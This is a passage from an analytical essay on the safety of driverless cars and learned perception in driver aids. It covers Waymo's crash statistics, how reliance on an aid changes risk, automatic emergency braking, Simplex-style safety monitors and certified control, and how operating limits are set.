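Driverless taxis test her claim about machine reasoning, because they have no human driver to supply the missing half. Most of the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, which publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 this covered 271.3 million driverless miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published an independent check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read each of the companies' crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims.

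| Who compiled it | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | All human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways | 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas and years | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
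| Swiss Re and Waymo | About 25 million | Claims for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer property damage claims, 90% fewer injury claims |

The size of the advantage depends on what the researchers count. Waymo's figure for injuries includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The results also vary by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

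Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the average human driver is a low standard of comparison. The comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mostly show what automatic braking can do. The insurance study partly addresses this objection, because Waymo had far fewer claims than even the newest cars, which usually have better safety features. Waymo also compares its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of an alert, sober driver, but it cannot compare their crash rates on the road because no one knows how many miles such drivers cover.

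Driverless crashes injure people less often than human-driven crashes partly because many driverless cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Above a certain severity, 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human-driven crashes. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its crashes set off airbags 82% less often than human crashes do, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

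Jang's paper is a preprint by a single author, who used a language model to sort the crash reports. Operators write these reports, and their wording affected the sorting. In 26 crashes, data on where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other one, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang therefore used the contact data for questions about who hit whom. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of report, read by people rather than a model.

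The types of crash bear more directly on Cummings's claim than the totals do. These are Waymo's counts of crashes with an injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With no other road user | 72 | 2 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

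Drivers at intersections must constantly guess what other people will do, yet the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes there. Jang found the same pattern with a method that doesn't need mileage and so can include other companies. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path were less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Either the cars have some substitute for top-down reasoning, or avoiding most crashes takes less of it than Cummings supposed, perhaps because fast reactions and constant attention are enough.

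The smallest improvement is in being struck from behind, the kind of crash that needless braking might cause. Cummings singled out these crashes among self-driving cars in *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, a later talk that drew on Californian crash data from 2022 and 2023. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars were struck from behind 40% less often than human drivers and ran into someone else 91% less often, so in most of the crashes that remain, another driver hits them. Sudden braking may still cause some of these, but not enough to make the total higher than for human drivers.

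Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, as the company itself says. At the US average of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death in the company's federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car hit him. Even a fleet with only one death would need to drive about 395 million miles to show that it is no deadlier than the US average.

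### Mistakes of context in the Waymo fleet

Waymo's cars still make the kind of mistakes Cummings described. In one collision, a car was following a police officer's hand signals at an intersection when something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car then failed to act on his instructions. A human driver would assume the officer was still there. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 over this crash and cars that had driven into closed freeway lanes. California had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

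Waymo's handling of school buses has been harder to fix. American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In Austin, a Waymo car stopped briefly for one, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The company changed its software in late 2025, but most of the violations NHTSA is now examining came after Waymo said the change was complete, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* in The Straits Times. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If so, the problem took at least one more round of work, which fits Cummings's doubt about repairing gaps one at a time.

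So her description of what these systems get wrong is better supported than her conclusion that they need a human overseer. The systems misread situations that a learner driver would understand, but in the cities where they work they crash much less often than people do.

The record weakens premise 1 only a little. It covers whole vehicles with many sensors, on roads the company chose, with remote staff the car can contact for help, so it provides little evidence about the single camera in a family car. It also became convincing only after years of driving, whereas premise 1 concerns what anyone can show in advance. Other driverless fleets don't publish their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for them.

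### What reliance does to the risk

As the blind-spot example showed, a driver who checks less because of an aid can still be safer with it, up to a limit. How much premise 3 matters depends on that limit. Suppose that an unaided driver misses 1% of hazards and that the aid misses 5%. The aid deals with every hazard it detects, so a crash happens only if both miss. If their misses are independent,

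risk with the aid = aid's miss rate × driver's miss rate.

A driver who watches as carefully as before still misses 1% of hazards, so the risk that both she and the aid miss a hazard is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, a twentieth of the risk without the aid. The table shows how this risk changes as she comes to rely on the aid.

| Driver's own miss rate | Both miss | Overall risk compared with no aid | Risk when the aid misses, compared with no aid |
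|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | One twentieth | The same |
| 5% | 0.25% | One quarter | 5 times as high |
| 10% | 0.5% | Half | 10 times as high |
| 20% | 1% | The same | 20 times as high |
| 40% | 2% | Twice as high | 40 times as high |

At 10%, the aid has cut the overall risk in half, yet a pedestrian whom it misses is ten times as likely to be hit as if the car had no aid. At 20% the overall gain has gone. In general, the driver can afford to miss a share of hazards equal to

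unaided miss rate ÷ aid's miss rate,

which here is 1% ÷ 5% = 20%. If the aid missed only 2% of hazards, she could miss half of them before she was worse off than without it. A better aid therefore leaves more room for inattention, although it probably encourages more of it too.

Nobody has measured these rates for a car on sale. On the Gothenburg test track, 28% of drivers crashed. That rate would exceed the limit in this example, but the true limit there is unknown because the test had no unaided group for comparison.

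### When both miss the same hazards

The calculation above assumes that the aid's misses are independent of the driver's, but darkness, rain and parked vans make hazards harder for both to see. The next table covers 10,000 imagined hazards, of which 1,000 are hard to see. It keeps the same average miss rates but concentrates the misses on the hard cases.

| | 9,000 easy hazards | 1,000 hard hazards | Total |
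|---|---|---|---|
| Aid misses | 90 (1%) | 410 (41%) | 500 (5%) |
| Unaided driver misses | 45 (0.5%) | 55 (5.5%) | 100 (1%) |
| Relying driver misses | 450 (5%) | 550 (55%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Aid and relying driver both miss | 4.5 | 225.5 | 230 (2.3%) |

If the driver and the aid miss hazards independently, a driver whose own miss rate has risen to 10% is still twice as safe as she was without the aid. If their misses are correlated, she is more than twice as likely to hit something as she was unaided, 230 times in 10,000 instead of 100. To stay as safe as she was unaided, she can then miss no more than about 4.3% of hazards, compared with 20% when the misses are independent.

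An attentive driver still benefits from the aid. If she still misses only 1% of hazards overall, she and the aid both miss about 23 in 10,000, less than a quarter of the 100 she would miss alone. Correlation alone therefore does not make the aid harmful, but correlation combined with reliance does, because the driver stops checking in the scenes where the aid is weakest.

The aid's misses can also fall on hazards the driver is likely to notice. If the aid caught all the hard hazards and its 500 misses were spread over the easy ones, a relying driver would miss about 25 of the same hazards, a quarter of the unaided risk. A sensor that works in the dark helps a driver more than one that doesn't, even if both have the same average performance.

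The relevant figure is how often drivers who are used to the aid miss the hazards that it misses. This can't be calculated from the average miss rates of the drivers and the aid. There is some reason to expect both to miss some of the same hazards, since automatic braking in recent cars performed worse in low light in NHTSA's preliminary tests, and people also see less at night.

### Crashes that stronger roles prevent

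Giving up AEB would mean losing a large safety benefit. In January 2025, PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data, reported that AEB had cut the rate at which cars rear-ended other vehicles by 49%. The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. Waymo puts the effect at about 50%, and adds that such crashes are only about a quarter of the total. AEB would then prevent roughly one crash in eight if every car had it and none had before. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that its new braking standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year in the United States.

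Restricting the detector to warnings would keep some of this benefit. According to the figures Cleij summarizes, about 80 of every 100 rear-end injury crashes would still happen with warnings alone, compared with about 55 with AEB, so removing automatic braking would allow about 25 more. A strict reading of the argument would also rule out warnings, since a chime can startle a driver into braking and drivers can come to rely on it, and still more crashes would then happen.

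Needless braking could cancel out some or all of this gain, because the percentages count only crashes in which the car with AEB hits the vehicle in front. They leave out crashes in which it brakes for nothing and is hit from behind. Every rear-end crash has a car that strikes and a car that is struck, so the two happen equally often across all traffic. If AEB halves the crashes in which a car strikes the one in front, needless braking would have to raise the number in which it is struck by half to cancel out the gain. The complaints about unwanted braking show that it causes some crashes, but give no sign of an increase that large.

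Some of AEB's benefit does not depend on a learned detector. Radar directly measures the distance and closing speed of a vehicle ahead, and engineers can write the braking rule by hand. Pedestrians are harder to detect by radar alone, so pedestrian AEB depends more on learned detectors, and its measured benefit is smaller. PARTS found that it reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. So Premise 4 is less clearly false for learned detectors than for emergency braking as a whole, although a 9% reduction still spares many people from injury.

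The safety case for partial automation is much weaker. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, described it as a convenience feature and not a safety technology. In 2026 IIHS repeated that supervising such a system is monotonous enough to wear down attention and that many drivers trust it too much. Researchers usually cannot tell whether the system was on during a crash, so crash studies like the 2024 one could miss a small benefit or harm. But if partial automation prevents few crashes, giving it up loses little safety, and premise 4 holds.

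Drivers have few occasions to rely on automatic emergency braking (AEB), because they do all the ordinary driving themselves and may go years without feeling it act. Partial automation takes over ordinary driving every day, so drivers have many more occasions to rely on it. AEB looks more dangerous if the two are judged only by how forcefully they can control the car, since it can brake harder than a lane-centring function can steer.

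### No harm or net benefit

The argument's conclusion depends on which standard a detector has to meet. Under a no-harm standard, a detector may be used in a role only if its failures leave the risk no higher than it would be without the detector. Under a net-benefit standard, the role is acceptable if it leads to fewer or milder crashes in total, including those the detector causes.

At the previous section's invented rates of one false trigger per 10,000 km and one rear-end collision per thousand false triggers, AEB causes one crash in 10 million km. Drivers meet 100 real emergencies over the same distance. If they would crash in ten of them without AEB, and AEB prevents five of those crashes, the total falls from ten to six. The system therefore meets the net-benefit standard but fails the no-harm standard because of the one crash it causes.

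The best reason for the stricter standard is that the one person hurt may not be among the five who were saved. The driver behind did not buy the car that stopped in front of her and may never have benefited from its brakes. Many people also think that injuring someone is worse than failing to prevent an injury, and would not let a carmaker justify injuring some people by preventing injuries to others.

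Uncertainty strengthens the case for confinement, because a total measured over past driving covers mostly ordinary scenes, and by premise 1 nobody knows how a detector will behave in rare ones. A software fault is also present in every car that runs the software, whereas a tired driver's lapse involves only one car. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. And if only totals counted, a manufacturer could leave a known fault unfixed as long as the product still saved more people than it hurt.

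However, an injury that automatic emergency braking (AEB) would have prevented matters as much as one caused by false braking. It is harder to identify, since investigators don't write reports about a function the car never had. A strict no-harm standard would also have kept airbags off the road, because they have killed some of the people they were meant to protect. After those deaths, the United States kept airbags but required gentler ones.

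Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, says in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In a RAND modelling study that Waymo cites, introducing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has an obvious interest in that result, and it applies only to cars that really are at least slightly safer, which, according to premise 1, nobody can show beforehand.

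A regulator could also ask for a net benefit within each group of road users, so that drivers do not become safer at the expense of pedestrians or the people behind them. This test would reject a system that reduces harm overall but increases it for one group, without rejecting every system that ever causes a crash. By Waymo's own figures, its cars would pass this test for injuries, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Crash studies of AEB that count only what happens in front of the car cannot be used to judge whether the driver behind benefits.

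### Removing the driver instead

If the problem with driver aids is that drivers rely on them, a designer can weaken the aid until nobody relies on it, or build a car that doesn't need a driver. In the University of York's *Driver assist*, the safety researcher Richard Hawkins notes that the safety case for many driver aids assumes the driver knows what is happening and can take back control, and that neither is necessarily true. He writes that this is why Waymo and others consider full autonomy safer than an aid that depends on the driver. Hawkins finds the question difficult, because aids that work correctly can make cars safer.

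The strongest argument for removing the driver is that the developer can no longer rely on her to handle failures. The designer of a driver aid can rate a rare failure as controllable by assuming that an attentive driver will handle it. The developer of a driverless car has to deal with the same failure in the car itself. A passenger can then read or sleep without adding to the risk, and the crash record measures the car alone instead of a mixture of software and human vigilance.

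But without a driver, the detector must be far better. In the reliance example, the driver missed 10% of hazards, but she and the aid together missed only 0.5%. The car alone would miss 5%, ten times as many as the pair and five times as many as an unaided driver. Removing the driver is safer than having no aid only if the car misses fewer than 1% of hazards. Even then, the car may be less safe than it would be with an attentive driver, if a carmaker could find a way to keep her attentive.

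Waymo's results suggest that its cars have passed that point on city streets in warm places. The results do not show that they have done so in snow, because Waymo's cities get very little of it, and the company has withdrawn from freeways while it works on how its cars handle closed lanes. A carmaker that sells to everyone cannot choose its roads this way, so for most cars the choice is still between weaker and stronger aids for a driver who may not be watching the road.

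## Ways to limit what a learned detector can do

A carmaker that doubts its detector can give it a role between only storing clips and fully controlling the brakes. It can cap how hard the detector may brake. In a car that drives itself, it can let a simpler program overrule the learned one.

### A detector that can only add braking

Suppose a car already has two sources of braking that involve no learning: the driver's foot, and a hand-written rule that brakes when the radar measures a short time to collision. Whichever asks for more sets the conventional demand. A learned camera detector adds a demand of its own, and the car combines them:

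braking = max(conventional demand, min(learned demand, cap)).

The min limits the learned demand to the cap. The max then takes the larger of that result and the conventional demand. The table uses a cap of 3 m/s², less than half the 7 m/s² of hard braking.

| Situation | Conventional demand | Learned demand | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a stopped car that the radar rule finds | 7 | 0 | 7 |
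| The detector misses a pedestrian, and so does the driver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The detector finds a pedestrian whom the driver has missed | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| False alarm on a clear road | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| False alarm while the driver slows for a bend | 2 | 7 | 3 |

In both misses, the car brakes exactly as it would without the learned detector. In both false alarms, it brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 7 m/s².

The rule that a detector may only add caution also prevents it from cancelling radar's false alarms, which designers may want it to do. Radar can mistake a steel plate for a stopped car, and a camera detector that finds no car there could cancel the braking if the rule allowed it. But it would also cancel the braking for any real car that it missed.

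Uber broke this rule in its Tempe test car by switching off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. One way to prioritize them is to follow whichever command is for harder braking.

The cap reduces the harm of a false alarm but doesn't remove it. One second of braking at 3 m/s² slows the car by about 11 km/h. If the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 4.5 metres, compared with 10.5 metres under hard braking. That is harmless for most followers, but a driver 7 metres behind who takes 2.5 seconds to react would still hit the car. The designer must also limit how long the braking lasts. If a false alarm braked the car from 80 km/h to a standstill, the gap would shrink by 33 metres, as it does in a hard stop, unless the driver behind used the extra time to brake harder than the car in front.

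These limits also weaken the response to real hazards. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 20 metres from a pedestrian. At 7 m/s² it stops after 14 metres. At 3 m/s² it hits her at about 31 km/h. If that weaker braking is also limited to one second, it hits her at about 39 km/h.

When the detector misses a hazard, the car still brakes at the conventional demand, but part of that demand comes from the driver pressing the brake pedal. A driver who has come to rely on the detector may brake late or not at all. Drivers may rely less on a function that only slows the car than on one that stops it, but most of the Gothenburg drivers who crashed had relied on a car that had never avoided an obstacle for them.

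The rule works for braking because braking demands can be ranked by strength, and braking harder is nearly always the more cautious response to whatever is ahead. Steering demands can't be ranked this way, since left is no more cautious than right. A detector that can only add caution cannot drive a car, because driving requires judging that the road is clear and moving off. In a self-driving car, the limit has to come from outside the learned software.

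### Perception Simplex

Aircraft designers have long paired a complex controller with a simpler one that can take over, a pattern known as a Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747. In the usual form of this architecture, both controllers depend on the same interpretation of the sensor data, and in a self-driving car that interpretation is the part most likely to be wrong.

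*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the simpler layer its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and no learning. A spinning lidar sends out a vertical fan of beams, 64 of them in the Waymo data the team used. The detector assumes that the lowest beam hits the road, then works upwards and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. Where it changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector treats that point and everything above it as an obstacle.

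Because the beams spread apart with distance, a low object far away can fit between two of them. From the beam angles and the height of the lidar, the researchers worked out the lowest obstacle that the method is certain to find at each distance. They then drew a straight line on or above those values. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be detected if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the detector's settings. If k were 0.005 and b were 0.1 metres, for example, the detector would find everything at least 20 cm tall at 20 metres and everything at least 40 cm tall at 60 metres. Engineers can also start from the height of an obstacle and calculate how far away the car will detect it, which leads to a safe speed. Nobody can derive such a formula for a detector that learned from examples.

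While the learned software drives, the safety layer repeats four steps:

1. It lists the obstacles in the lidar data.
2. It checks whether the learned software's own detections cover each of them.
3. For any that they don't cover, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop, given the obstacle's position, speed and greatest possible acceleration.
4. If they could, it brakes to a full stop, which the design treats as safe.

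Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid a collision if it knows which parts of the road are occupied, so the safety layer never identifies whether an obstacle is a lorry or a sofa.

If the learned software detects the obstacle after all, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. The researchers give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than crashing into other vehicles, and the safety layer cannot judge which is worse. The design therefore corrects only one kind of error, an obstacle missing from the learned software's list.

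The paper cites the fatal Tempe crash, among others, as evidence that such a layer is needed. But Uber's software had detected the pedestrian and mispredicted her path, so a check for missing obstacles would probably have found nothing to correct.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found these too. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting one vehicle into two boxes. By the rule of three, no misses in 7,565 independent cases would put the miss rate below about 0.04%. But the same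 vehicles and people appear in many images, so there are far fewer independent cases.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at between 18 and 144 km/h. In a third of these, they deleted the stationary vehicle from the learned software's output. They had calculated a safe speed of 64 km/h for this car and sensor. Below that speed, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked from the first instant, though even that car can hit an obstacle that starts within its stopping distance. Above 64 km/h, the safety layer had more collisions than the car that braked from the first instant.

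The guarantee has several gaps:

- It covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The safety layer may brake for a pedestrian who walks into the road, but nothing guarantees that it will do so in time.
- It requires the lidar beams to return. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 75 metres in clear air would shrink to 75 cm in dense fog.
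- It covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise to reduce false alarms, and the proof does not rule out that they discard a real obstacle.

It also leaves out how often the safety layer brakes for no reason. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) explains why a simple sensor makes needless braking likely. A laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian, for whom a car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow down. A car that stops for everything the laser detects is too cautious to be very useful.

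### Letting learned software soften the braking

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) aims to make the safety layer less cautious by letting it use some of the learned software's output, which standards for safety-critical software normally forbid. The safety layer uses learned lane detection to decide how strongly to respond to an obstacle that the learned software has missed. It brakes as before if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator if the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away.

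Before braking, the safety layer can also send the driving software the location of the missed obstacle and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes.

The researchers tested the use of lane detection in a simulator, with ten runs for each system and obstacle position. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned software's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

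| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a crash | Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a crash | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane detection only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex was so cautious that it ended nine trips out of ten early because of a harmless obstacle in the next lane. With lane detection, it ended only three out of ten early. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car never finished the route, with or without lane detection, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a different simulator, where the driving software could make a new plan, cars that received the safety layer's information completed 29 of 39 runs. The team never tested lane detection together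 with sharing the safety layer's information. The lane detection tests took place in daylight, in clear weather and without traffic.

The new design breaks the rule that learned output may only add caution, because a lane-detection error can now weaken the braking for a real obstacle. The researchers allow this only if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither uses the other's output. The car then still brakes safely if only obstacle detection fails. The researchers prohibit the safety layer from using any learned output that also feeds the obstacle detector, because one error could then disable both.

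If lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, the risk is higher than with Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a dangerous action by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if nothing corrects it, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer.

| System | Probability of a dangerous action when both fail | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
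|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues call the increase in overall risk marginal and note that neither design guarantees safety in this case. With the invented values in the table, the probability nearly triples. How much this matters on the road depends on how often both fail at once. In the lane-detection tests, both outputs came from one learned model using the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or heavy rain could plausibly make both wrong. The tests cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct.

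### Asking the driving software for evidence

Jackson and colleagues argued in 2021 that a monitor with its own simplified perception could not be simple enough to verify and also prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions while intervening only when necessary. They illustrated the conflict with snow, which reflects lidar beams. A monitor that brakes for a few nearby lidar points will stop for snowflakes on an empty road, but one that waits for many nearby points may let the car hit a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow takes complicated code that is hard to verify. Perception Simplex fits this argument, because its core can be verified and it prevented the collisions in the lane tests, but it often stopped unnecessarily.

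Their alternative, certified control, makes the main software assemble evidence that its next action is safe. To keep driving ahead, it must submit a certificate, a selection of lidar points that together show the lane is clear. A small monitor then checks three things:

- Every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
- The points reach the edges of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

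An obstacle wider and taller than the gaps would have blocked at least one beam, so a certificate that passes all three checks rules it out. The main software can use any method to filter out the snow, including a learned one. If it also filters out a fallen branch, it leaves a gap in the points, and the monitor rejects the certificate. In the full design, the lidar also signs each point so that the main software cannot add a fake one.

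The monitor needed 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificate. The team proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the checks correctly. They also tested the system on a one-tenth scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when there was only confetti ahead and rejected them when the researchers had altered the main software to ignore the cables. These were demonstrations, and the team did not measure error rates. The monitor is also known to have two limitations. It can miss a tall but very thin object that fits between the points, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

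Perception Simplex lets the car keep going unless the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned software has missed, whereas certified control stops the car unless the main software shows that the lane is clear. Under certified control, a software bug can therefore stop the car on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this becomes "more problematic when safety interventions are themselves risky". This is a serious weakness on a busy motorway, where a sudden stop endangers the driver behind.

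### When better driving software weakens the monitor

A separate monitor seems to remove the need for the enormous test distances implied by the rule of three. Suppose the driving software creates one dangerous situation per 100,000 km and the monitor fails to resolve one in 100 of them. Multiplying the two rates gives one crash per 10 million km, and engineers can measure each rate with far less driving than measuring the crash rate directly would take. They could then retrain the driving software and measure only its new rate of dangerous situations.

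Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed in simulation that this reasoning can fail. They paired five versions of a learned driving program, taken from successive stages of its training, with the same monitor, a hand-written program that used lidar to trigger emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 simulated trips without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed each trip and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before any crash.

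The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Crashes per km that the monitor prevented | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Share of crashes prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km that remained | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per km. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as before would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

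The monitor was the same in both cases, but the driving software put it in different situations. Training had removed many of the dangerous situations that the monitor could resolve, so those it could not resolve made up a larger share of the rest. That alone would lower the monitor's success rate without making the car less safe. The car became less safe because the newer version also got into more situations that the monitor could not resolve (last row of the table).

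Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. Even the best version of their very immature driving software crashed about once every 2 to 3 km without the monitor. Every version was safer with the monitor, but the simulation did not allow the monitor to cause crashes through false braking. They conclude that engineers must test the driving software and the monitor together after every change to the learned part, which brings back much of the testing that a separate monitor was supposed to avoid.

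A mathematical guarantee only partly solves this problem. An obstacle that meets the conditions of Perception Simplex remains detectable whichever version of the learned software is in use. But retraining can change how many dangerous situations meet those conditions. If a new version stopped missing parked cars but still missed pedestrians stepping off the kerb, the safety layer would prevent a smaller share of crashes, even though its proof was still correct.

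## How operating limits are set

The lidar guarantee behind Perception Simplex holds only in clear air and below a calculated speed, so it protects people only if something keeps the car within those conditions. A function's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for, and it can also exclude specific conditions, such as cross traffic or worn lane markings.

A cap on braking restricts a detector everywhere, while an operational design domain (ODD) removes its authority only where it fails too often. To set an ODD, designers have to decide what failure rate is too high and then find the conditions in which the detector exceeds it.

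### From hazards to error targets

The National Academies committee describes an approach called scenario-driven development, in which engineers divide the ODD into situations and set requirements for each. For a pedestrian detector, the work could run as follows:

1. List the hazards, such as missing a pedestrian or braking for nothing.
2. Break the proposed ODD into scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing an unlit road in rain.
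3. Set an error target for each scenario.
4. Gather training data for each scenario, and separate data for testing.
5. Test the detector in each scenario.
6. Where it fails, improve it or exclude the scenario from the ODD.

An error target can start from the crash rate that the designer is prepared to tolerate:

allowed miss rate = tolerable crash rate ÷ (rate at which the hazard occurs × share of the detector's misses that the driver also fails to handle).

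The invented figures below allow one crash per 100 million km of driving in each scenario.

| Scenario | Hazard occurs once per | Driver also fails | Allowed miss rate | Miss rate in tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 million km | 10% | 10% | 2% | Keep |
| Unlit road at night | 2 million km | 40% | 5% | 12% | Improve or exclude |
| Heavy rain | 10 million km | 25% | 40% | 30% | Keep |

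The detector misses 30% of pedestrians in heavy rain but still passes, because crashes are averaged over all driving. This average understates the risk to someone walking in the rain. If heavy rain makes up 5% of driving, and the designer instead counts crashes per kilometre driven in heavy rain, the allowed miss rate drops from 40% to 2% and the detector fails.

The targets also depend on what the designer assumes about drivers. If drivers who have come to rely on the aid fail to handle 60% of its misses on a clear day, instead of 10%, the allowed miss rate for clear days falls from 10% to 1.7%, and the detector fails to meet the limit in its easiest scenario.

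Engineers estimate how much data they need to reach an accuracy target by training the detector on increasing amounts of data, plotting its accuracy, and extending the resulting learning curve. The committee also wants a separate team to set its own data requirements for the tests. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 5% takes 60 independent trials without a miss, which is feasible for one scenario.

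### A speed limit from detection range

Some limits follow from simple mechanics. A car must be able to stop within the distance at which it detects an obstacle. If v is its speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration, the distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

The first term is the reaction distance and the second the braking distance. Solving for v gives the highest speed for a detection range d:

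v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t).

| Detection range | Delay | Deceleration | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0.5 s, the car brakes itself | 7 m/s² | 92 km/h |
| 30 m | 0.5 s, the car brakes itself | 7 m/s² | 62 km/h |
| 60 m | 1.5 s, the driver brakes | 7 m/s² | 73 km/h |
| 60 m | 0.5 s, the car brakes itself | 4 m/s², slippery road | 72 km/h |

At 92 km/h, the car travels about 13 metres before it starts to brake and 47 metres while braking. Halving the range lowers the limit by only a third, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The third row shows a drawback of confining a detector to warnings. With the same detector, the limit falls from 92 km/h to 73 because the car has to wait for the driver to respond.

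The range in the formula has to be the distance at which the detector finds nearly every obstacle that matters. If it finds half of all pedestrians at 60 metres but almost all of them only within 30 metres, the limit is 62 km/h. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary and already in view. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead, a longer sensor range does not help, and the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 49 km/h or less.

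### Failures with nothing broken

A car can brake for a steel plate in the road even when every part of it is working as designed. ISO 26262, the standard behind the ASIL ratings, deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover this hazard. ISO 21448 does, as a matter of "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. In its terms, the plate is a triggering condition.

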